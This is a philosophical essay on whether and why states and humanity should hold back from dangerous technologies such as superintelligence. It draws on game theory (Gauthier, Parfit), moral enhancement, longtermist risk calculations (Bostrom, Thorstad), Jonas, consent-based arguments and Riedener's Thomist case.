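It may also be impossible to exclude a cheat without breaking the agreement with everyone else. Uzan-Milofsky gives the example of athletes who agree not to take steroids. If one of them suspects a single competitor of cheating, he can't take steroids against that competitor and stay clean against the others, because they are all in the same race. A halt among several states has the same weakness. If France suspected Russia of secretly developing a banned weapon and resumed its own work in response, it would also break its bargain with Japan. A system that penalised only the suspect would bring back the enforcement that Gauthier hoped to avoid.

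### When the disposition has done its work

Suppose two states agree to close their laboratories, and one must close its own a month before the other. Once the first state has done so, the second has already gained everything it could from being trustworthy, so a purely self-interested government would now want to stop being trustworthy.

MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, makes this objection in general terms. If it is rational to adopt the disposition to cooperate, the same reasoning makes it rational to drop it once the other side has cooperated. Gauthier could reply that the disposition has to be permanent, since nobody would trust it otherwise. MacIntosh accepts that this is a reason to want a permanent disposition beforehand. But it doesn't follow that acting on it later is rational, and a person who could escape it then would have good reason to.

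Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives an example in which it is rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. When the robber tortures him, the man says it is agony and asks him to continue. Threats no longer work on the man, so the robber can only flee. Taking the drug was rational, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational. So even if Gauthier is right that becoming a constrained maximiser is in a person's interest, he needs a further argument to show that keeping a promise against that interest is rational when the time comes.

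MacIntosh thinks Gauthier has to choose between two accounts of the disposition. It might be a mechanism, like a reflex or a compulsion, that makes people cooperate whatever they want at the time. That would constrain them, but their cooperation would be neither voluntary nor rational. Or it might be a new preference for dealing fairly with people who share that preference. Cooperation would then be voluntary and rational, because it is what they now want most, but nothing would be constraining them. MacIntosh prefers the second account, which implies that people escape the dilemma by coming to want something different.

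If the aim is only to make a halt last, it doesn't matter whether the final act of compliance counts as rational, as long as it happens. States could use something like MacIntosh's mechanism by making their restraint hard to undo. A government that dismantled its chip factories and then changed its mind would need several years to rebuild them, which would give the other parties time to notice. This works only for things that can be dismantled, which rules out what a country's scientists already know.

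### Changing the payoffs or changing the people

Parfit calls a theory "directly collectively self-defeating" if, when everyone successfully follows it, each person achieves their own aims less well than if nobody had. Self-interest is often self-defeating in this way. Anyone who does what is best for himself does better than he would by acting otherwise, so the problem arises only when everyone does it. Parfit adds that most people are in this position even though few are purely selfish, since the same thing happens if each does what is best for his family.

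He is cautious about applying this to an arms race. In a true prisoner's dilemma, neither side's choice can influence the other's. That may hold for secret research, but rivals can usually see weapons being produced or deployed, and they make similar decisions repeatedly. Cheating today may cause the other side to cheat tomorrow, so even a selfish state may do better by keeping the agreement.

The five-actor model illustrates how much repetition can achieve. Suppose that the actors choose again every year, that going ahead is always worth 6, and that any cheating leads all five to go ahead from the next year on. A cheater gains 4 in the first year and loses 4 in every later year. If we ignore the small chance that a catastrophe ends the series, cheating pays only if each year has less than a 50% chance of being followed by another. In an ordinary arms race, the chance is well above that.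 In a race to superintelligence it may not be, because a state that expects to win outright this year, as the Foole expects to win a kingdom, doesn't expect another round.

Where repetition is not enough, Parfit distinguishes political solutions, which change people's situation, from psychological ones, which change the people. A political solution may make the selfish choice impossible, as inescapable taxation does, or use rewards and penalties to make it unattractive. He notes that a penalty can work without being carried out, since if deserters are certain to be shot, there may be no deserters. But someone has to bring a political solution about, and this creates a further dilemma, since everyone benefits whether or not they helped. For example, most states would like a treaty to have good inspectors but would prefer that others pay for them.

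Parfit describes four moral changes that could solve any dilemma of this kind. The model shows how they differ when going ahead is worth 6.

Trustworthy actors can keep an agreement even when cheating pays. Each promises to hold back if the others make the same promise, and then keeps its word. This requires an agreement, but the actors don't have to care about one another.

An actor that is reluctant to free-ride holds back if it believes that many others are holding back too. This reluctance turns the dilemma into an assurance game, so restraint could still collapse if the actors lost confidence in one another.

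A Kantian actor does only what it could rationally will everyone to do. It could not will that all five actors go ahead, because each would end up 4 worse off than if all had held back. It therefore holds back even if the other four go ahead, in which case it ends up at −8.

*Altruism.* When an actor cheats, the others lose twice what it gains, so it will hold back if it gives their losses more than half the weight it gives its own gain.

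Parfit thinks moral solutions are often better than political ones, partly because nobody has to enforce them. Laws cannot easily catch either people who fail to help strangers or governments that fund research in secret. But he also observes that situations are easier to change than people. Most moral solutions are also of limited use if the actors apply them only among themselves. When going ahead is worth 12, a Kantian who considers only the five actors could will that all of them do so. Even an altruist who cared about the other four as much as himself would go ahead, since he would gain 10 and the others would together lose 8.

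### Moral enhancement as a means of survival

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in a 2008 paper and in *Unfit for the Future* (2012) that humanity's survival may depend on finding drugs or genetic treatments that strengthen altruism and the sense of fairness. Human moral feelings evolved in small groups with simple weapons, so people care most about their relatives and the near future, and are hardly more upset by a thousand deaths than by ten. Meanwhile, science keeps reducing the number of people it takes to do enormous harm. Persson and Savulescu feared that making people more intelligent without making them morally better would only speed this up. They wanted traditional moral education to continue, but didn't expect it to change people quickly enough.

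Suppose each person able to release an engineered plague has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. With 1,000 such people, the yearly risk of a release is 0.1%, and with a million it is 63%. A treatment that made each of the million ten times less likely to do it would cut the risk to about 10%. If only half of them took it, the risk would still be 42%, and the people most inclined to mass murder would probably be among those who refused. This is why Persson and Savulescu suggested in 2008 that a safe and effective treatment should be compulsory, like schooling or fluoride in drinking water.

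With the same numbers, even treating everyone would leave an intolerable risk. The only remaining option would be to control materials and watch laboratories so that fewer people could release a plague. Persson and Savulescu accepted that liberal democracies might also need more surveillance, so they saw moral enhancement as an addition to political measures.

The British philosopher John Harris objected in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that good conduct has moral value only if people are free to do wrong. He took this idea from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes mankind able to stand "though free to fall". Harris thought that freedom lies in the gap between knowing what is right and doing it, and that a treatment that made wrongdoing unthinkable would close that gap. He also doubted that stronger feelings would be directed at the right people, since it is right to dislike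 some people, and preferred to improve people's reasoning and knowledge.

Persson and Savulescu answered that someone who is kind by nature is no less free than someone who is cruel, so a person made kinder by a drug need not be less free either. They added that some loss of freedom might be worth accepting to prevent the worst crimes. The first reply seems right for treatments that people choose and that leave them able to act on their own reasons. It is less convincing for compulsory treatments, where someone else has decided what a person will care about. Harris's objection is also limited, because it does not extend to physical controls. Locking up plague samples takes away a freedom to do wrong, but few people think the world is worse for it, and it does not affect the freedom of the will that Harris defends. Anyone who shares his concern therefore has a reason to prefer inspection and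 control of materials wherever they would be enough.

Moral enhancement would also run into the problem it is supposed to solve. Rivals might take advantage of a country that made only its own people more willing to hold back. Every government might want the whole world treated but prefer to exempt its own population. When only a few large projects can build a technology, restraint depends on a small number of leaders and engineers, who would be in the best position to avoid treatment.

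### Values held because they are useful

Persson and Savulescu's argument gives humanity a prudential reason to acquire moral motives, and Gauthier's gives individuals one. Both raise the question of what happens to such motives when they stop being useful. If a government respects a weapons ban only because doing so is good for the country, its compliance should end once a secret violation would be better for the country, which is exactly when the ban depends on that compliance.

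MacIntosh's choice between mechanism and preference also applies here. People who have come to value keeping agreements for its own sake will not stop merely because cheating has become safe, but they no longer hold that value because it is useful. They can have self-interested reasons to acquire the value, but they cannot keep making it depend on self-interest afterwards. A government that kept checking whether its principles still served its interests would be treating them as policies that it could drop when they did not.

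Parfit's example of a writer called Kate suggests that a useful value can still last. Kate's strongest desire is that her books should be as good as possible. She often works until she is exhausted and depressed, and she believes she is then acting against her own interests. But without the desire she would be worse off, because her work would bore her. She can't switch it off just for the bad days, so she keeps it and accepts them. By contrast, the drug in the robbery case was useful for a quarter of an hour, and the man would have been glad to be rid of it once the police arrived.

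A value adopted for its usefulness is likely to last if it is worth having overall and hard to suspend for a single occasion. Honesty in a civil service may be like this, since officials who learn to deceive foreign inspectors may then deceive their own ministers. A treaty commitment is usually easier to suspend, because many treaties let a state withdraw after a few months' notice, and a new leader may not share the attitudes of the one who signed.

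Moral values can also keep a ban in place after the danger has passed. If researchers found a reliable way to make a dangerous technology safe, a purely prudential ban would lapse, as it should, but a moral taboo might survive for generations and deprive people of cures the technology could provide. Following the advice from Bostrom's calculations to wait and then launch requires people to stop firmly and later start again, and a strong taboo makes it harder to start again even though it helps them stop.

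### Common values or common interests

Rivals don't need to share many values to hold back together. Uzan-Milofsky cites the economist Robert Sugden, who finds contract theories attractive partly because they let people cooperate for mutual benefit without agreeing on what is good. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles while each hoped the other's political system would fail. Shared values don't guarantee peace, either. Kant recalled a remark attributed to Francis I of France that he and his "brother" Charles V both wanted Milan.

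Common interests are enough to sustain a halt if both sides lose heavily when it fails and inspectors can find violations in time. The two sides must also believe each other's threats and agree on certain facts, such as how dangerous the technology is and what counts as a violation. Neither side has to care what happens to the other.

Inspection works less well when cheating is easier to hide. If most of the danger came from better algorithms rather than from huge data centres, a halt would depend on scientists reporting their colleagues' work, even against their own government's wishes. Some might do so out of fear for their own lives. But one scientist's report would reduce the overall risk only slightly, and the scientist could lose their career or freedom, so most who came forward would probably do so because they thought it was right. They would need only a narrow value, a refusal to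 take part in secret work that endangers everyone, which people with very different religions and politics could hold.

A bargain for mutual advantage also protects only those who have something to offer. Hobbes's covenant-breaker fears losing his allies, and Gauthier's constrained maximisers cooperate with people who can cooperate in return. A small country without a laboratory has little to offer the states that have one, and people who will be born in 200 years have nothing to offer. Two governments could reach an agreement, inspect each other honestly and keep every promise, and still agree to take a risk that the small country and those future people would have refused.

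## Moral grounds for restraint

Any objection on behalf of people left out of such a bargain has to be moral. Philosophers and theologians have offered several, which start from different premises and rule out different amounts of risk.

### People who would never be born

Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thinks the difference between the two wars is very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people think the second difference is greater. Survivors could rebuild, and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so if its whole possible history were a single day, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second.

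He expects two groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would count the lost happiness of future people. The second group cares little about total happiness but values science, art and progress towards a just world, and would expect the highest achievements to come in later centuries. The argument therefore needs only the premise that those centuries would probably contain something of great value, which people can accept without being utilitarians.

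Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, considers a future in which humanity lasts another billion years, with 10 billion people alive at any time and each living for 100 years. In that future 10^17 people would live, so raising its probability by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^−8, is worth as much in expectation as saving a billion lives for certain. Bostrom concluded from similar reasoning that utilitarians should devote all their efforts to reducing existential risk.

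Numbers this large would justify a halt in the case that self-interest left open in the five-actor model. In that case, going ahead was worth 12 to each actor, and a halt was justified only if outsiders would lose more than 200 in a catastrophe. If each actor represents a billion people, whose deaths make up its own loss of 200, then the loss of 10^17 future people would be 20 billion on the same scale. Even if a future life counted for a millionth of a present one, the loss would be 20,000, a hundred times the threshold for a halt.

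Beckstead, in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, lists four ethical questions on which such conclusions depend. He answers that it is important that people exist in the future, that each further period of flourishing adds no less value than the one before, that we should not discount future benefits, and that we should maximise expected value in a one-off gamble with a low probability and very high stakes. A different answer to any of these questions can shrink the result enormously. For example, at a discount rate of 3% a year, a life saved 500 years from now is worth less than a two-millionth of a life saved today.

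Tiny probabilities of catastrophe are an awkward basis for a moral argument for restraint. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger uses research on existential risk to exploit a descendant of Blaise Pascal who always maximises expected value. The trick works on anyone who thinks a big enough prize can make up for any lack of credibility. But a state that believes its own project carries a 5% risk of extinction has a reason to stop that doesn't depend on a tiny probability.

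Many people reject Beckstead's first answer, at least as utilitarians understand it. Lewis (2018) explains in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* that the usual argument assumes that creating someone who lives happily for 50 years is as good as giving 50 more happy years to someone already alive. On a person-affecting view, someone who is never born misses nothing. The main difference between Parfit's two wars is then the deaths of the last 1%, about 80 million people.

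But the person-affecting view has trouble with future people who do exist and come to harm. Parfit imagines a community that chooses a risky energy policy, which raises living standards slightly for two centuries and then causes a catastrophe that kills thousands. The policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the victims would never have existed under a safe policy. If their lives were worth living until the catastrophe, the risky policy was worse for no one. Parfit was sure there must be a moral objection to choosing it, but he couldn't find the principle that explained why. He suggested hiding this result from the people who decide on nuclear energy, because they would be more likely to decide rightly if they falsely believed that the victims would be worse off. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, thinks some of Parfit's paradoxes about the future have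 solutions that Parfit overlooked.

A long halt on AI would change who is born in the same way. On a strict person-affecting view, people alive in 2200 therefore don't count, including any whom a badly controlled technology would injure. Also counting future people who will exist whatever we choose hardly helps, because that includes almost nobody born that late. Most people want to dismiss the complaints of those who are never born but accept the complaints of those who are born and harmed, and Parfit's example shows how difficult it is to do both.

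### Does the danger ever end?

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), David Thorstad accepts that future people count and that maximising expected value is right. But he argues that the future may be worth far less than it seems, because a species that faces a high risk of extinction every century is unlikely to last long.

Suppose that every century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

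v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% a century, this equals the value of four centuries. At 0.1%, it equals the value of 999.

Suppose people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f and leave all later risks unchanged. Their chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v/r, counting both this century and the expected future after it, so the benefit is fr × v/r, or fv. Since r has dropped out, halving a 20% risk is worth the same as halving a 2% risk, and removing this century's risk entirely is worth only one extra century. Removing a fixed amount of risk is worth less when the risk starts high, because people who escape one danger will probably fall victim to another soon. One percentage point is worth half a century when the risk is 2%, but a twentieth of a century when it is 20%.

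Thorstad tests several assumptions that could raise the value of reducing risk. If each century is more valuable than the last by a constant amount, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth is worth half a century. If value grows with the square of time, it is worth 4.5 centuries. If every century is equally valuable but people could somehow cut the risk by a tenth in all of them, the benefit would be only five ninths of a century.

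What rescues the argument is the assumption that the danger will soon pass. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", which begins when a civilisation acquires the means to destroy itself and ends if it learns to control them. Suppose the high risk r lasts for N centuries and then falls to a low level s for good. A safe future is worth V = v(1 − s)/s, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

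fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N − 1) × V

The table gives the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting a 20% risk by a tenth.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

(Thorstad's text gives 160 for a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula and table give 16.) Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of death on each day of a weekend with someone who faces it every day for a year. It makes sense for the first person to spend a great deal on surviving. The second will almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

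Concern for future people is a much stronger reason for a halt that is used to reduce the danger than for one that only delays it. A moratorium that only postpones the danger is worth at most about as much as the time it adds. One that gives people time to make the technology permanently safe, or to build institutions that can control it, could be worth hundreds of times more.

Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass, because technology created it and future technology will be more powerful. Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that richer societies would spend more on safety until the risk fell towards zero. Thorstad replies that the risks from AI and engineered diseases grow with knowledge rather than with consumption, and that safety technology can itself be dangerous. For example, a device that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also send one towards it. He leaves aside the possibility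 that AI will end the danger, because answering it would take too long.

The essay *Extinction risk and longtermism* contrasts nuclear war, a risk that people run again every year, with the creation of superintelligence, which may be a danger they pass through only once. Uncertainty about the level of risk also raises the estimated chance of long survival. The Stern Review, a British government study of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, which leaves less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this rate is at least ten times too high. At a tenth of the rate, the chance of surviving that long would be about 37%. If the two estimates are equally likely to be right, the chance is about 18%.

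The essay suggests a 5 or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. Five per cent of the 160 centuries in the table is eight centuries, well above Thorstad's limit of one. When a reader asked why the figure wasn't 0.5%, which would yield less than one century, the author called it a subjective judgement. But if safety meant a further billion years, the 160 centuries would become about 160,000, and even a 0.5% chance of it would be worth 800 centuries. The disagreement is then again about whether a small chance of an enormous future should decide policy.

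Even under Thorstad's simplest model, there is a strong case for some treaties. If a century of human life consists of 10 billion long lives, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a billion lives. A donor who cuts the risk by a trillionth gains a hundredth of a life, and Thorstad is right that helping a few people out of poverty may do more good. His result is a serious objection to efforts that would barely reduce the risk, but a much weaker objection to an agreement between the few states that create most of it.

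### Jonas and the priority of bad forecasts

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, defended a duty to future humanity that doesn't involve adding up lives. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1980) asks whether prudence is our only reason not to saw off the branch we are sitting on. He answers that everyone who will ever live is on the branch with us, so people now alive have "more than a prudential duty" to keep the species going. His best-known rule is to act so that the effects are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life", a reformulation of Kant's categorical imperative according to The Transnational's *The Imperative of Responsibility* (2023).

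Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, traces the reasoning behind the rule. Living things have purposes, and Jonas holds that a world with purposes is better than one without. Only human beings can take responsibility for themselves and for other living things. Technology has now given them the power to end human life, a power that earlier moral philosophers never had to consider. Humanity's first duty is therefore to ensure that beings capable of responsibility continue to exist, so nobody may gamble with "the existence or the essence of man as a whole".

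Jonas's duty is not owed to any particular future person, so it holds even though our choices determine who is born. The word "essence" also extends the duty beyond preventing extinction, so a technology that left everyone alive but no longer capable of responsibility would violate it too. The argument is weakest in its premise that purpose is better than its absence. Jonas acknowledged that accepting this premise might be a matter of ultimate metaphysical choice, and that he was relying on a preference his readers already had.

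Jonas drew from the same duty the rule that prophecies of doom should have priority over prophecies of bliss, because the stakes are enormous and our ability to predict what technology will do is always behind our ability to build it. He also thought that fear helps people discover what they value, since we know what we don't want much sooner than what we do. He distinguished this fear from the kind Hobbes described, which comes by itself when death is near. He thought that ordinary fear could mostly prevent nuclear war. But a slow disaster that will strike other people after we are dead doesn't frighten us in the same way, so he thought we have to cultivate fear by imagining the disaster.

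Taken literally, the rule can forbid every option, including delay, if any imaginable disaster counts. Building superintelligence might kill everyone, but not building it might leave humanity with no defence against an engineered plague. Similarly, people could misuse asteroid deflection, but without it a large asteroid might kill everyone.

Jonas's duty is narrower than this objection assumes, because it concerns only gambles with humanity as a whole. The deaths of people who miss out on a new medicine are terrible, but they don't threaten the species. On this reading, people must not accept a risk of extinction to gain benefits, but they may compare one risk of extinction with another. Suppose that launching a superintelligence now carries a 10% risk of extinction, and that waiting 30 years would make it safe but expose humanity to other extinction risks of 0.1% a year. Waiting then carries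 a total risk of about 3%, so the rule favours waiting.

The narrower rule gives an answer, but it would not allow people to run even a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction to save millions of lives. Shulman and Thornley criticised longtermism for going too far in the same way. A workable version would need a threshold for how credible a bad forecast must be before it overrides ordinary benefits, and some way of learning from mistakes. Jonas wrote, in a passage quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, that a prophecy of doom "is made to avert its coming", and that it would be unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards if things turned out less badly. That is fair to people whose warnings worked, but it equally protects those who were wrong from the start.

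Jonas expected the duty he proposed to demand austerity, and he wondered whether a benign tyranny or a "noble lie" might be necessary to impose it. Dinneen reads these remarks as warnings, meant to persuade people to change while they still have a choice.

### Risk without consent

Suppose everyone's life expectancy would rise if a company launched a superintelligence. With Bostrom's basic figures, a launch with a 20% risk raises it from 40 years to 1,120. A woman who understands this still refuses to accept the risk, because she would rather be almost certain of seeing her daughter grow up. If the company launches anyway, does it wrong her?

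The moral argument for restraint has three steps. First, people have a claim against others who would expose them to a serious risk of death. Second, only the person at risk can waive that claim, and an expected benefit does not count as a waiver. Third, building a dangerous technology exposes everyone to such a risk, including those who have refused it. Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery illustrates this. A surgeon who drugged a patient and operated against his will would wrong him, even if the operation was in his interest and succeeded.

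Imposing the risk is wrong even if the disaster never happens. Riedener gives the example of someone who speeds over a pedestrian crossing to be on time for a faculty meeting. The driver doesn't want to hurt anyone and might not, but has no right to take the chance. Throwing stones off a cliff is also wrong, even if it would kill a passer-by in only 5% of cases. With many risky activities, the person responsible can at least compensate the victim or the victim's family, but after extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

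But every policy imposes some risk on people who never agreed to it. Drivers endanger pedestrians, power stations pollute the air, and a new hospital brings more traffic to its street. If each person could veto any risk, nobody could do much. Delay also harms people who never agreed to it, such as a man with an incurable disease when a halt stops others from developing his cure.

The sick man's complaint is usually weaker than the woman's, because a disease will kill him, whereas the company would kill her. But his complaint still has some weight, because a government that bans a technology not only fails to help him but also stops others who are willing to try. Advocates of a halt who appeal to consent therefore have to explain why her refusal to accept the gamble counts for more than his refusal to accept the delay. Part of the answer is that people can still look for a cure by safer means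 during a halt, but no one would survive if the gamble ended the world.

A more practical principle would allow people to impose risks on others under certain conditions. Road traffic meets several of them. An American has about a 0.1% chance of dying in a car accident in a given decade. Most people who bear this risk also drive or depend on deliveries, they elect the governments that set speed limits, and safer ways of getting the same benefits would cost a lot. A launch at a 20% risk would be 200 times as dangerous, and most of those exposed would have no say over the company or its government. Americans are about 4% of the world's people, so even a unanimous American vote couldn't give consent for the rest.

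This version no longer forbids everything, but it leaves the limit undefined. A vote may be enough to authorise a small additional risk, but it is much less clear that 51% of humanity could authorise a 20% risk for the other 49%. People born in the next century cannot vote on it at all.

### What earlier generations left

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord lists five moral foundations for concern about existential risk: the future, the present, the past, civilisational virtue and cosmic significance. (Civilisational virtue treats humanity as a single agent with a character of its own, which raises separate questions.)

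The argument from the past is that people now alive owe a debt to earlier generations, from whom they inherited languages, laws, medicines and works of art. They can't repay those generations. They can only look after what they inherited and pass it on, so they shouldn't gamble with all of it. A contributor to the online discussion *Existential risk for non-consequentialists* attributes a related view to the American political philosopher Michael Sandel, who thinks that scientific, artistic and religious traditions and the chain of generations have value beyond what they give to individuals.

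The debt to the past is a reason to prevent catastrophes from which humanity would recover, as well as extinction. Parfit's argument, by contrast, rests on the loss of humanity's long future. If 99% of people died and the survivors lost every book and every skill but rebuilt over 10,000 years, most of that future would still be ahead, but much of what earlier generations had handed down would be gone.

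However, it is unclear what the dead would have wanted. Many of them devoted their lives to curing diseases, and they might regard a long halt as a betrayal of their work. Some of their traditions also deserved to end. It is also unclear from the argument how much the living must give up. Another contributor to the same discussion observed that philosophers who defend human survival on such grounds tend to give them about the same weight as everyday moral reasons, which could easily outweigh them.

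The argument from cosmic significance is that humans may be the only beings in the universe who can understand it or act morally, so if they went extinct, there might be no one left who could do either. Nobody knows whether humans are the only such beings. The argument also gives no clear reason to object if intelligent machines replaced us, since they would still be able to understand the universe.

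### A religious argument

Riedener asks what followers of Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian, should think about human extinction. He considers only cases in which people cause it themselves and no other intelligence takes their place. He finds three objections:

1. Aquinas held that God's plan for human beings shows in their natural inclinations, which include having children and seeking the truth. Not everyone has to have children, but humanity as a whole has a duty to continue. Extinction would be a complete and irreversible failure to fulfil it.
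2. The gravest sin is pride, or claiming powers that belong to God. Decisions over life and death are among those powers. People who died out because they couldn't control their own technology would have overestimated themselves, and in doing so would have prevented an enormous number of lives.
3. Humans are the only physical creatures made in God's image. For a utilitarian, a world of flourishing societies is better only in degree than a world with one lizard enjoying the sun. For Aquinas the difference is one of kind.

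Riedener then answers three reasons a believer might have for doing nothing. Trust in God doesn't excuse drivers from checking their brakes, and the Bible contains more visions of the end than promises of endless survival. Good intentions don't excuse carelessness, and Aquinas thought that someone who kills by accident without "due care" is in a sense guilty of homicide. Christians may put their neighbours first when they give to charity, but that doesn't make it any less wrong to do something that will kill a person in a thousand years.

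This last reply leads to Riedener's most distinctive conclusion, that reducing existential risk is a negative duty, like the duty not to kill. A utilitarian weighs this work against other good causes, such as helping the poor, but Riedener holds that nobody can discharge the duty by being generous elsewhere. A company could not make up for endangering the world by giving its profits to hospitals. The same morality forbids Christians to kill, lie or steal to reduce the risk, which would rule out Jonas's noble lie.

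Riedener's argument is most convincing for precautions that require little sacrifice. Aquinas allowed people to cause a foreseen harm if the good they intended was in proportion to it and they had no safer way to achieve it. Riedener says measures such as safety research would hardly reduce the benefits of new technologies, so omitting them is inexcusable. A halt of several decades would reduce those benefits greatly, so someone would have to judge what is proportionate. Riedener also replaces Aquinas's remarks on unlikely consequences with the modern idea of expected value. This is sensible, but it brings back much of the weighing that a strict duty was supposed to exclude.

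Unbelievers will not accept the theological premises, but Riedener thinks they could still accept the central ideas that humans have a role and limits they should respect, and that humanity has a special value. He leaves open whether people who turned themselves into a non-human AI would have failed in that role or fulfilled it.

### Who should give up the benefits

Even if everyone agreed that the world should hold back on dangerous technologies, they would still have to decide how to share the burden. A bargain over that burden can benefit everyone and still be unfair.

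In the unequal version of the five-actor model, one leading country stands to gain far more than the others, and all five do better if the other four pay it to stop. But the four would then be paying the leader not to endanger them, much as shopkeepers pay a gang not to burn down their shops. If the other four have a right not to face the risk, the leader should stop without being paid.

That conclusion changes when poorer countries would lose something they badly need. A ten-year halt might slow economic growth in a rich country, but it might deprive a country with a high rate of malaria of a vaccine that AI would have helped to design. The people who would die while waiting did little to create the danger, and the companies that created it may already have profited. Under common principles of fairness, the burden falls on those who caused a problem, those most able to bear it or those who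 gained most. Each of these principles implies that rich countries with advanced laboratories should bear most of the burden, for example by sharing the safe uses of AI and paying for existing medicines where people lack them.

Fairness determines how a burden should be divided, but not how large it should be. An unfair treaty also doesn't entitle a country to run a dangerous project. A poor state that refuses to join because the terms favour the rich has a legitimate complaint against the rich states, but its project would also endanger people in other poor countries, who did it no wrong.

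### If rivals go ahead

The arguments differ most over what an actor should do when its rivals refuse to stop.

| Moral ground | How much risk is acceptable | Who bears the cost | If rivals go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future people | very little, if lasting safety is possible | people now alive | stop if this lowers the total risk |
| Jonas's duty | none to humanity as a whole | people now alive | no clear answer |
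| Consent | small risks under accountable rules | those who want to go ahead | stop, unless those at risk agree |
| The past | no definite limit | people now alive | stop if this protects what they inherited |
| Riedener's duty | what remains after due care | whoever runs the project | stop, with a possible exception |
| Fairness | sets no limit | those responsible or best able to pay | a smaller share of the burden |

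In the five-actor model, an actor that holds back lowers the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point even if the other four go ahead. Anyone who gives much weight to future people should therefore want it to hold back alone, although its own payoff would be −8 instead of −4. The race to superintelligence can be different. Suppose a reckless rival will certainly build a system with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and a careful state could finish first with a 5% risk. If the careful state stops, the risk triples, so concern for future people becomes a reason to build.

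A strict duty not to endanger others still forbids it, just as a doctor may not kill one patient to save three from a murderer. Riedener's version of the duty might allow an exception, since the state would aim to prevent a greater danger and might have no other way. If the state relied on consent, it would have to ask the people it exposes whether they preferred its 5% risk to the rival's 15%. Many might, but they would probably first want to know whether the state had tried to stop the rival by other means.

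Each rival can excuse racing by saying that it is the more careful one. If both believe this, at least one is wrong, and each may be hurrying only because the other is. A government that wants to race for the sake of humanity therefore needs good evidence that its rival won't stop, that its own system will be safer, and that it can finish first without giving up the caution that was supposed to justify racing.

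## Whether humanity has an interest in its own survival

A government can claim to act for humanity's sake whether it races to build a dangerous technology or stops, as if humanity were a single party with something to lose. Some writers do describe humanity as one agent that must be prudent if it wants to last. If they are right, prudence and morality no longer conflict, because everyone the technology could harm, now or in a thousand years, belongs to the agent that decides whether to build it.

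### A species in its adolescence

The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a time of perils and humanity's technological adolescence, an image that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, borrowed in 2026. In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan (1994) imagines intelligent species on many planets that discover the laws of nature and suddenly gain the power to save or destroy life on a vast scale. Some of them "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and come through safely, while others, less lucky or less prudent, perish.

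Sagan's claim is a prediction about which civilisations last. Suppose half of all civilisations are careful and have a 90% chance of surviving, while the other half are reckless and have a 10% chance. Nine out of ten survivors will then have been careful. But this gives a civilisation a reason to be careful only if it already has a reason to survive, and Sagan assumes that it does.

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, compares humanity's lifespan to a person's. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and humans have existed for about 200,000. If a million years were an 80-year life, humanity would be 16, which Ord considers old enough to get into serious trouble. On the same scale, a government's four-year term lasts just under three hours and a century lasts about three days. Ord puts humanity's total risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. A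 teenager who planned only three hours ahead and ran a one-in-six risk of death every three days would be extraordinarily reckless.

Ord calls such failings civilisational vices, and the corresponding strengths, such as patience and prudence, civilisational virtues. The philosopher Anders Sandberg (2025) argues in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks* that a civilisation can have virtues, and that they need not be those of its members. For example, scientific institutions can weed out mistakes even though individual scientists may be biased and stubborn. A patient civilisation can also require its members to act impatiently, or the reverse. This kind of patience differs from that of someone who saves for retirement, because people who left coal in the ground for later generations might be worse off themselves.

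A civilisation's motives matter too. Sandberg points out that a totalitarian state can be peaceful, and so can a world whose nuclear powers are too frightened to fight, but neither is peaceful for a good reason. By this standard, a halt on AI that lasted only because every government feared sabotage would keep people safe without showing that humanity had become wiser.

Ord allows that these virtues might have moral importance in themselves or might just be a useful way to identify humanity's weaknesses. The second reading is easier to defend, since anyone who wants humanity to last can agree that planning only three hours ahead is a weakness. But it doesn't explain why anyone should want humanity to last.

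### Who gains from humanity's prudence

Prudence makes sense for an individual because the person who makes the sacrifice also gets the benefit, as when someone endures an hour at the dentist to keep their teeth. If humanity gives up a technology to protect its distant future, people now alive make the sacrifice and people born thousands of years later benefit. An adolescent who dies in a car crash loses his own adulthood, but no one now alive would live to see humanity's distant future. The American philosopher John Rawls made a similar objection to utilitarianism, that it treats separate people's lives as if they were parts of one life.

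Humanity might have an interest in surviving if it could fare well or badly in its own right. Sandberg doubts that it can, because a civilisation doesn't appear to have experiences, and it is hard to imagine one suffering while all its members do well. If Sandberg is right, "humanity's interest" has to mean the interests of human beings, and the argument depends on which human beings are counted. People now alive would be fewer than one in ten million of the 10^17 people in the future Riedener considered.

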